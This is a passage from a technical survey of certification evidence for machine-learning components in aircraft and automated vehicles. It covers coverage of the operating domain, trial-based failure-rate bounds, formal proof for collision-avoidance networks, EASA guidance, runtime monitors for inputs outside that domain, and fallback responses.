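The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so coverage helped to find difficult cases. Critics had claimed that coverage was unrelated to errors on natural inputs, and Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal. But a certifier would want the fifth column, which shows what appears in use but not in training, and that column barely changes while accuracy collapses. The last column follows accuracy much better, although it shows what appears in training but not in use.

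Even among covered images, the network misread 79% at 90 degrees, because none of the four factors recorded rotation directly. The map region captured some of the rotation, and coverage did not correlate with error in initial experiments without that factor. Coverage will also be an unreliable sign of success in a domain that omits an important attribute.

Covering full combinations is much harder. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs of VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises aircraft to climb or descend, into 55,296,000 combinations. They reduce these to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then remove combinations that can't lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no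 more than 3,200 feet a minute covers at most about 533 feet in ten seconds. If the closest approach is ten seconds away and aircraft count as dangerously close within 100 feet, a vertical gap of more than 633 feet is safe. They also remove cases where the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 combinations.

The 1.97 million recorded states cover only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62% of them. Successive records from one encounter are much alike, so a large file can contain little variety. The method does list the missing combinations, which the developer can then simulate.

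Stefani and colleagues believe the reduction from 192,000 keeps every safety-relevant combination. The limit based on climb rate is convincing as long as the other aircraft flies level. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is less convincing, because bad advice could turn one of them back towards the other. Most of the reduction came earlier, when they ignored the previous advice, even though the system takes it as an input. They describe coverage as "necessary but not sufficient for safety", since one record covers a combination even if the model gave the wrong answer there.

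### Failure rates from clean trials

The next step is to measure how often the model fails. A simple plan is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the model only if it passes them all. If the model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a model at the limit of what they can accept to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

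(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this gives 298.07, so 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times lower needs about ten times as many trials.

That figure applies to the mix of conditions in the trials. To support the same claim separately for all 65,536 combinations, the small aircraft would need about 19.6 million clean flights. Supporting it for each pair of conditions takes far fewer, because each flight counts towards 28 pairs. A balanced plan needs 299 × 16 = 4,784 flights. But those flights can cover at most about 7% of the full combinations, so they could easily miss a fault that appears only when five or six conditions occur together.

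To pass reliably, a model must fail much less often than the 1% limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate has to be about 0.035%. The testers can choose in advance a plan that allows some failures, such as one failure in 473 trials. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the result is a new frozen model and the count starts again. The developer also needs fresh trials, because a model adjusted to pass the old ones will do better on them than on new ones.

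The trials also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second takes 299 images of the same parked car in ten seconds, but the images are so alike that together they count as little more than one trial.

For rare failures, the required mileage quickly becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, starts from a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same formula, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, longer than most manufacturers would leave a model frozen. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

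Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual limit for catastrophic failures on a large aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. Showing that software meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously. Redundancy doesn't solve the problem, because a developer who multiplies the failure rates of two versions has to show that they fail independently, and failures of both versions together are also too rare to measure by testing.

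Confidence in conventional aviation software comes from how engineers specify, write and check it, so nobody has to measure such rates. That process provides less assurance for a frozen network. This may explain why the draft aviation standard stops at "major" failures, although the committee may have had other reasons. The usual limit for those failures is one in 100,000 flight hours, and testing to that limit is at least feasible because 100 copies could complete the necessary 300,000 failure-free hours in about four months.

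### The assumption about future conditions

All of these figures assume that the test conditions come from the same distribution as the conditions of use. Cody and colleagues point out that even the more rigorous standard methods in machine learning, such as repeatedly holding back a different part of the data, only test performance under that assumption. The assumption often fails in practice because seasons change and customers find new uses for a product. If an opponent chooses the conditions, how often they occurred in the past can be a very poor guide to how often they will occur.

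There is a limit on how much harm a distribution shift can do. Give each trial a loss ℓ(x) between 0 and 1, where 0 is a success and 1 is a complete failure. The risk is the average loss. If P is the distribution in testing and P′ the one in service, the change in risk is

R′ − R = Σ (P′(x) − P(x)) × ℓ(x)

The sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever P′ is greater than P and 0 everywhere else. It can't exceed the total of the positive differences, which is called the total variation distance d. The risk in service is therefore at most R + d.

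In the earlier table of light bands, the positive differences are 5, 8 and 7 percentage points, which add up to 20, so d is 0.2. If the model's risk was 1% in testing, it could be up to 21% in service. The earlier calculation with a share s of untested images is a special case of the same idea.

The 21% bound is too pessimistic for this example, because it allows for conditions the testers never saw, and they flew in all four bands. If all the failures happened below 10 lux, the model failed on a third of those flights, since they were 3% of the test and the total risk was 1%. They will be 10% of flights in service, which raises the total risk to 3.3%. No other split of the failures between the bands gives a worse result, as long as the flights within each band stay similar to those in the test. This is a good reason to include a few trials in every condition, even the rare ones.

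A standard inequality limits d to √(D/2). At D = 0.05, the edge of the "excellent" rating, d could therefore be as high as 0.16, and the bound would allow a risk of almost 17% in service for a model with a test risk of 1%. Even an "excellent" rating is not very reassuring if the model fails badly in conditions that the data under-represent.

Developers can rarely calculate d for everything that affects a model. The distance for light alone is a minimum, because adding attributes can only increase it. For raw images, d may be close to 1, since two cameras can leave slightly different patterns of noise in every picture. The bound could then be about 101%, which is too high to be useful. It also assumes that the condition x includes everything that determines the loss. In practice, engineers use the calculation to see which shifts would do the most damage, then collect data on those.

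### Testing control in a closed loop

A control model makes the assumption about future conditions harder to satisfy, because its commands help to determine its later inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem for a model that copies an expert. If the model makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, then in the worst case its total mistakes over T steps grow with εT² instead of εT. This is because an early mistake can put the model in situations the expert never encountered, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. This is an upper limit, and many controllers stay below it because they recover from small errors.

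Testers connect a particular controller to a simulator to find out whether it recovers. The simulator computes what the sensors would report, the model issues a command, and the simulator moves the vehicle before starting the next step. One complete run counts as one trial, so the rule above requires 299 runs without a failure.

The collision-avoidance data came from a loop of this kind. Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and at about 30 seconds an automatic function began carrying out the system's advice. The aircraft's climb and descent rates then clustered around the few values the system recommends, and only 64% of the bins for vertical rate contained any data. A retrained model that gave different advice would produce a different cluster. The developer of a control model therefore has to recheck representativeness after every retraining, even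 if the weather and traffic have not changed.

Clean runs in a simulator show only that the model works in the simulator. In the vertical encounters, only one aircraft took avoiding action, and in the horizontal ones it always flew at 865 feet per second. Real traffic varies more than this, so the developer has to repeat some of the runs with the real vehicle and check that the results agree, particularly near the edges of the domain, where the simulator's physics may be least accurate.

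Perception models can also need closed-loop tests. Stored images may be enough if the small aircraft only reports the vehicles it finds. But if it turns to follow a vehicle, the perception model is part of the loop, because a missed detection changes the next image.

### Where proof is possible

Trials test only a sample of the domain, while a proof can cover every input within a stated range. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original logic was a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, reproduces a domain for it with six attributes: the time until the aircraft are too close, the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds.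 Each network handles one range of times and one previous advisory, so it takes only the other five attributes as inputs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks. One property is that the network must never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and approaching fast. The solver searches for any input in those ranges that breaks this rule. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the ranges, including those nobody tested.

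This works because the networks have a simple structure. Each has 300 units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Once the solver fixes which units pass their input through, the whole network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can solve. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units to consider, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. Katz and colleagues proved many of the properties they tried, but some searches ran out of time and others found inputs that violated the property. Such an input is also useful because it gives the developer an exact case to fix.

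Proving a rule about one piece of advice doesn't prove that two aircraft will miss each other. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined limits on the networks' outputs with limits on how the aircraft can move, then followed every possible encounter forward in time. They proved simplified versions of the system safe, but some encounters became potentially unsafe when they let the aircraft move more freely. The proof therefore depends on an assumption about how pilots and aircraft behave, which must be checked by ordinary means.

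The same approach is much harder for perception. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels gives the model 40,000 inputs, and more inputs make the search slower. The bigger difficulty is stating what to prove. A solver can use a range such as "distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet", but it can't use "all images of a runway in haze", because no simple formula separates those images from all other possible arrangements of pixels.

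Engineers can prove something narrower, such as that a model still finds the runway in one stored image if every pixel changes by no more than 1%. They can also add a mathematical model of haze to that image and cover every density up to a limit. Both proofs cover only images close to those the developer already has. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a different method for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A second network is trained to produce the camera image from the aircraft's position and angle, plus a few numbers for other variation. The solver then has only a handful of inputs to handle, but the result covers only images that the second network can produce, which excludes wet taxiways if the network never learned to produce them.

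Formal proof can supply much of the evidence that a small control model works inside its domain, but the evidence for perception models still comes mainly from data and trials. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found that formal proof meets only some certification objectives and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

### The EASA and Daedalean studies and the rules that followed

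EASA, the European aviation regulator, started to organise this evidence into a certification process through two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. The first, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), used a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway as its main example. It extended aviation's V-shaped development process, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of verification, into a W. The added middle part covers data collection, training and checks on the trained model. The second study (2021) dealt with topics the first had left open, including explainability and converting the trained model into the software that runs on the aircraft. Neither study certified a product, but EASA built its later guidance around the W-shaped process.

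ForMuLA, a third joint study, which EASA and Collins Aerospace published in 2023, tried some of the measurements on a model that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. It compared the durations of flight phases with a target distribution. According to Stefani and colleagues, the study reported that this test could reject data that looked right to the eye. ForMuLA also divided the domain into sections and checked whether each contained enough examples, but only for two simple attributes, and the researchers judged the result by looking at a chart.

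EASA's March 2024 concept paper set objectives for the evidence: data that follow the intended distribution, test data that cover the whole model-level domain, and a check on pairs of attributes. It doesn't specify how much coverage is enough. Werner's thesis found no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods a developer should use, and Stefani and colleagues tried to supply some in their two 2026 papers.

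EASA published its proposed AI rules in November 2025, and they are still not final. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists only the first proposal. EASA tells authorities to ask whether a developer's evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and says the amount of evidence should match the risk.

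The newest version of the concept paper also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. A developer who applies now can therefore use the objectives as a guide, but has to propose thresholds for coverage and representativeness and persuade the authority to accept them.

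## Detecting that the system has left its domain

A frozen model usually keeps returning answers after the system has left its domain, so developers add a runtime monitor, which checks during use whether the system is still inside its domain or the model can still be trusted. A monitor can check the operating conditions the developer specified, how closely the model's input resembles its training data, or how the model itself behaves. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) puts all three into one framework and tests them together on a camera system that finds runways.

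### What each monitor can detect

A check on declared conditions compares sensor readings with the written limits. On a landing aircraft, satellite positioning can supply the distance and angle to the runway, and inertial sensors can supply roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify such rules line by line, so this monitor is the easiest to certify. It can't detect a condition that has no written limit or no sensor.

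*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines such limits for a self-parking car. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest fog has visibility below 60 metres. The paper then refines the limits with decision trees, which sort simulated runs by a series of yes-or-no questions. A person still needs to review the resulting rules because they can conflict. One published rule puts a car above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts a car above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain stays below a certain rate, so a car at 60 km/h can satisfy both.

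Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues use a simple version that reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixels are). They fit a curve to the distribution of each number across the training images and reject any new image that falls in an extreme tail, such as the last 1%. This can catch smoke even if nobody listed it, as long as it pushes one of the four numbers into a tail. A lorry parked on the runway may leave all four almost unchanged, so detecting unfamiliar content requires a more complex method.

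A monitor can check the model's behaviour using its internal values or its outputs. Dario and colleagues record the values in the last internal layer each time the model correctly finds a runway in training. They sort these values into groups and draw a box around each group. In use, a detection is suspect if its values fall outside every box. Other monitors use the model's confidence score, or run several models and look for disagreement.

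*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter check on the internal values. It notes that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. The proposed monitor discards an answer when the internal features that usually support it are missing, even if the image looks normal and the answer is confident.

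The system can also check whether the model's outputs are consistent over time. In the invented runway example from earlier, the camera shows a 45-metre runway as 60 pixels wide from 1,500 metres away. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second gets 7 metres closer in a tenth of a second, so the runway should grow by about 0.3 pixels. A jump to 75 pixels would mean the aircraft had moved 300 metres closer in that time, which is impossible. This check takes little computation and needs no extra sensor. It won't catch a model that steadily tracks a parallel taxiway, because the taxiway also grows at a believable rate. Dario and colleagues include consistency checks in their framework, but their experiment treats each image separately, so it doesn't test consistency over time.

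### The runway experiment

The domain in the experiment requires marked, fully visible runways, clear daylight, no bad weather, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone" of permitted positions and attitudes, such as a distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images were inside the cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest, then trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept images of five others for validation.

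They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the model reported a false runway, missed the real one, or drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. The first three columns of figures below give their results as percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
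|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Declared conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input resemblance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected about 41% of the images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number of images had been rejected at random. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and the monitor of the model's behaviour achieved most of that improvement alone.

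Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the gains from three monitors that rejected images at random would add up at least as well. They accept that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in a safety-critical system. They chose simple methods to illustrate the framework, so better versions of each monitor might perform much better.

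A second test corrupted the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the check on declared conditions couldn't detect the corruption. Fog was outside the written domain, but the dataset had no weather records to check.

The input monitor worked much better here. In medium fog, it reduced missed errors from 26.1% of images to 6.2%, but it also rejected correct answers on 58.7%. With light noise, it rejected almost every image, though the model was right on 68% of them. It did badly on medium frosted blur, where the model failed on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught only 6.0%. Adding the behaviour monitor still left errors on 27.5% of images undetected.

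The behaviour monitor caught few errors on corrupted images. Under heavy noise, the model failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught 4.7%. One possible reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it may have nothing to examine when the model finds no runway.

### Leaving the domain and being wrong are different events

The figures for the uncorrupted images also show how often the model was right on each side of the domain's boundary, at least for the landing cone.

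| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the landing cone | 63.9% | 15.6% |
| Outside the landing cone | 15.9% | 4.6% |

The model was right on about 80% of images inside the cone and 78% of those outside it, although it had never trained on images from outside. More than three-quarters of its errors were on images inside the cone. A perfect check on position and attitude would therefore miss most of the errors and reject many correct answers.

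*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for European roads to explain the difference between an input outside the domain and one the model has not learned. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may contain too few examples for the model to learn the sign. Even with enough examples, the model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. A location check would help only with the Chinese sign.

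Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject wrong answers and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute, partly because nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar inputs begin. Their image classifier was right on 93.7% of the original test images. As they increased the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any of those steps could count as the boundary. It is much clearer whether an answer is wrong, at least when someone has labelled the image.

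They also tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They paired each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks, giving 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. In most of the scenarios with new objects, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it did worse on the other two types. The ranking of six real monitors depended on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors.

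The 7% figure probably understates the problem in ordinary use, because it depends on how many images are unfamiliar. Take a classifier that is right on 93.7% of familiar images and always wrong on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss about 6% of the classifier's errors if half the images were unfamiliar, but about 76% if only 2% were, because most of the errors would then be on familiar images.

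Guérin and colleagues also found a simple way to improve monitors. Developers usually build a monitor from all the training images, including those the model gets wrong. When the researchers left those images out, a monitor that used boxes caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with about the same share of false alarms among its rejections. Dario and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, used this method for their own boxes. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong answers and accept right ones, regardless of where the input came from.

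This is a good way to score monitors, but a certifier still has reason to want a domain check, because developers also tested the error monitor only on the data they had. A system therefore needs both an error monitor and a domain check.

### Learning a domain that a monitor can check

A developer may not know in advance which conditions make a model fail. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learn those conditions from simulation and express them using quantities the system can measure. They tried the method on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline as it taxis. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer version that takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller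 uses these estimates to steer.

The method has five steps.

1. The developer describes the possible surroundings in a short program. For TaxiNet, the time ran from 6 am to 6 pm, it rained in a third of runs, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. A flight simulator runs the whole system in conditions drawn from that program. It records whether the aircraft meets a safety requirement, in this case to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline within ten seconds and stay there.
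3. The developer keeps only the data that an aircraft could measure reliably in use.
4. The developer cuts each run into short segments and labels each one by what happened shortly afterwards. A segment counted as safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of ten time steps, starting five steps later. The delay teaches the monitor to give a warning before the aircraft has drifted too far.
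5. An algorithm learns a decision tree that predicts the label from the measurements. Torfah and colleagues weighted it to prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

The resulting tree is both a monitor and a description of a domain. The first tree was built from 500 simulations and used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, conditions that few engineers would have thought to exclude from a domain. The aircraft's own shadow was visible at those times and caused the network to make errors. Alarms were much rarer under heavy afternoon cloud, when there was no shadow.

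Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the measurements and used segments of ten time steps. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps over the marks, and a stand-in for a human pilot brought the aircraft back to the centre. The aircraft recovered from short patches of skid marks.

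The first monitor couldn't warn of skid marks because its data didn't include them. As with an attribute missing from a written domain, only the remaining failures revealed the gap. A simulator can supply the location of skid marks, but a real aircraft would need a runway survey or a camera to find them, and Torfah and colleagues advise against having the monitor use TaxiNet's camera. They illustrate the monitors with example runs and give no rates for false alarms or missed failures, so the experiment is better evidence that the method finds causes of failure than that the monitors are reliable.

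Developers can also fix the model. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) had already identified the shadow problem and removed it by retraining TaxiNet on images from the affected times and weather. Like any retrained model, the new version needs its own evidence.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can be accurate and still give mostly false alarms if departures from the domain are rare. Suppose 2% of flight segments are outside the domain, and the monitor detects 95% of those but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the segments inside it. Out of 10,000 segments, 200 are outside the domain, and the monitor detects 190 of them. The other 9,800 are inside, and they produce 490 false alarms. Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28%, are true.

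The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 49 times as many segments inside the domain as outside it. To make half the alarms true while still catching 95% of departures, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.9%. If the system operated somewhere with 20% of segments outside the domain, 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Crews who learn to trust the alarm during a stormy season may therefore get mostly false alarms when the weather is calm.

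Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, which the developer can adjust. The table shows the effect of adjusting the threshold, assuming that scores inside and outside the domain follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 95% and 5% figures above.

| Departures caught | False-alarm rate | Missed departures per 10,000 segments | False alarms per 10,000 segments | Share of alarms that are true |
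|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.8% | 2 | 1,643 | 11% |
| 95% | 5% | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| 83% | 1% | 34 | 98 | 63% |
| 58% | 0.1% | 84 | 10 | 92% |

No threshold in the table gives both few false alarms and few missed departures. The most sensitive setting misses the fewest departures, but Torfah and colleagues warn that people typically disregard a monitor that raises many alarms. If the crew ignores half the alarms at the 95% setting, 105 of the 200 departures get no response, about three times as many as at the stricter 83% setting if the crew responded to every alarm. Making the response automatic removes this problem, but the system then reacts unnecessarily 490 times in 10,000 segments. How much that matters depends on what the reaction is.

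Developers can sometimes get a better trade-off by waiting for alarms on two segments in a row. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the monitor still catches about 90% of departures that last two segments. But the alarm comes one segment later, and the mistakes are rarely independent, because a condition that causes a false alarm in one segment, such as low sun, is usually still present in the next.

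Only a monitor that separates the two groups better can improve both columns at once. Building one may require better data or another sensor, and in some cases no amount of training data will be enough.

### What training data can teach a detector

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually learns from familiar ones alone, since nobody can collect examples of everything else. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this can work. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any available detector could achieve. They wanted this to hold whatever unfamiliar data the detector later met. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the results more fully.

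Detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, a domain might permit wet runways but exclude icy ones. Wet tarmac and clear ice can look the same to a camera, so a detector can't always distinguish them from an image alone, even if it is trained on more pictures of wet runways.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when the two groups never overlap, because a finite set of training examples is consistent with many different boundaries, including some that pass between the examples. For one common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in this general setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images of 200 by 200 pixels, so meeting it is of little practical help.

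Detectors may still work in practice despite these results. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style from familiar ones. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They agree that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on how much data can be collected. But detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates the two groups. Suppose every unfamiliar image differs in brightness by more than 10 units from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any image within 10 units of a training example and reject the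 rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar image, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar range.

They also distinguish between eventually having enough data and knowing in advance how much will be enough. With a gap alone, the learner may have to keep collecting data until it has enough. If the familiar data also fit inside a region of known size, the learner can fix the number of examples in advance. A certifier would much prefer this, because the developer can then commit to a dataset before seeing the results. A written domain with firm limits may help establish that region's size.

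Images taken just inside and just outside a written domain often look almost identical. If the lower limit on visibility is 1,500 metres, an image taken at 1,501 metres is inside the domain and one taken at 1,499 metres is outside. A detector trained on images is therefore likely to reject a snow-covered runway much more reliably than an approach just below the visibility limit. Measuring visibility directly is a better way to detect that the limit has been crossed.

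### Shared sensors and safety margins

A separate measurement also matters because a monitor that shares the model's sensor can fail along with the model. A dirty lens may blur the runway and hide the signs that something is wrong. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues recommend that the monitor check the weather and the time of day, and not use the camera images or the network's output.

Software faults can have the same effect. Hodge and colleagues' examples include a program that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that requires Fahrenheit. In the reverse case, a monitor interprets a Fahrenheit value as Celsius. At 30 °F there may be ice on the runway, but the monitor processes the reading as 30 °C, which is well inside the domain. The same error affects any other component that uses the reading. An attacker who deliberately deceives a shared sensor could also defeat the model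 and the monitor together.

The usual reply is to use independent sensors and leave a margin inside the written limits. Both help. Suppose the developer adds a second monitor with its own sensor, also with a 95% catch rate and 5% false alarms, and the system responds if either monitor raises an alarm. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25% of departures. But the combined false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%, so the share of true alarms in the earlier example falls from 28% to 17%. The second sensor also adds weight and maintenance. Heavy fog could still blind a camera and a laser together, and the monitors would then miss more departures than calculated.

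The drawback of a margin is more predictable. Suppose the visibility limit is 1,500 metres and the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres. For a 95% chance of an alarm when the true visibility is exactly 1,500 metres, the developer has to set the alarm at about 1,665 metres. If visibility can fall by 100 metres a minute and the pilot needs two minutes to take over, the alarm has to be set at about 1,865 metres. The operator loses most of the flying time when visibility is between 1,500 and 1,865 metres, even though the approval covers those conditions and the model may work well in them.

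## What happens when a system leaves its domain

A monitor's alarm is useful only if something acts on it. Engineers call the response the fallback. A person may take over, or the system may stop, land, or switch to a simpler program. The fallback has to work in the conditions that triggered it. The main model's approval doesn't cover those conditions, so a certifier needs separate evidence that the fallback works in them.

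### Who has to respond

J3016 assigns the fallback according to the level of automation, whether the system has left its domain or developed a fault. A Level 3 feature asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person, who doesn't have to watch the road until asked, either drives on or brings the car to a safe stop.

A Level 4 feature has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, even if the passengers are asleep or the vehicle is empty. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

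Level 3 depends on warning the driver before the car leaves its domain. At 108 km/h, a car travels 300 metres while a driver takes ten seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. That distance is manageable when the domain ends at a motorway exit, which the map shows kilometres ahead. But the monitor may not detect a bank of fog until the car enters it, and the feature must then drive outside its domain for those ten seconds.

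### What counts as a minimal risk condition

Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" does not have to be the safest available outcome under J3016. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, found a deeper ambiguity. Because J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type of failure and the surroundings, the term can mean either the best state that a particular automated system can reach or the state that a competent system ought to reach. Smith proposes calling the first the "attainable minimal risk condition" and the second the "expected minimal risk condition".

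The attainable and expected conditions are the same if a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driver, human or automated, could get the car to the shoulder, so both conditions are a stop in the lane. They differ if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors. The automated system may only be able to stop in the lane, but the car itself could still reach the shoulder, so stopping on the shoulder is the expected condition. In Smith's view, the system has failed, although the failure may be excusable.

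Without this distinction, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system achieves, every system that can stop achieves one, and a basic Level 3 feature that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond would qualify as Level 4. Smith admits that his proposal requires separating the automated system from the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to do. For example, it isn't obvious whether the brake actuator is part of the automated system.

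Industry has been more accepting of a stop in the lane. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguishes "park vehicle", which means stopping out of traffic, from "stop-in-path". It prefers parking but counts stopping in the path as valid in a sudden white-out, on a flooded road, or when several sensors give conflicting readings. Smith would probably agree about a flood that blocks the road, but he would probably count the sensor conflict as a failure of the automated system, because the car can still reach the shoulder.

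The consortium also notes that J3016 has no acceptance criteria for a minimal risk condition. Without them, a developer can meet the requirement with a car that stops on a railway crossing. A safety case therefore has to supply the criteria by listing the end states the vehicle may use and the circumstances that justify each one.

### Choosing a response for the machine

Cars can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. The main options have different requirements.

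| Response | What it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | working brakes and a suitable place | a car blocks an ambulance; a train stops in a smoke-filled tunnel |
| Land | clear ground and a way to check that it is clear | a drone comes down on a person or a road |
| Return | a known position and enough energy | jamming misleads the navigation, or a headwind drains the battery |
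| Hold | clear airspace and enough energy | an aircraft circles until it has too little fuel for anything else |
| Hand over | a person with time, attention and a working link | the person takes control without understanding the situation |
| Switch to a simpler controller | reliable measurements and limits the controller can respect | the conditions are outside the simpler controller's limits too |

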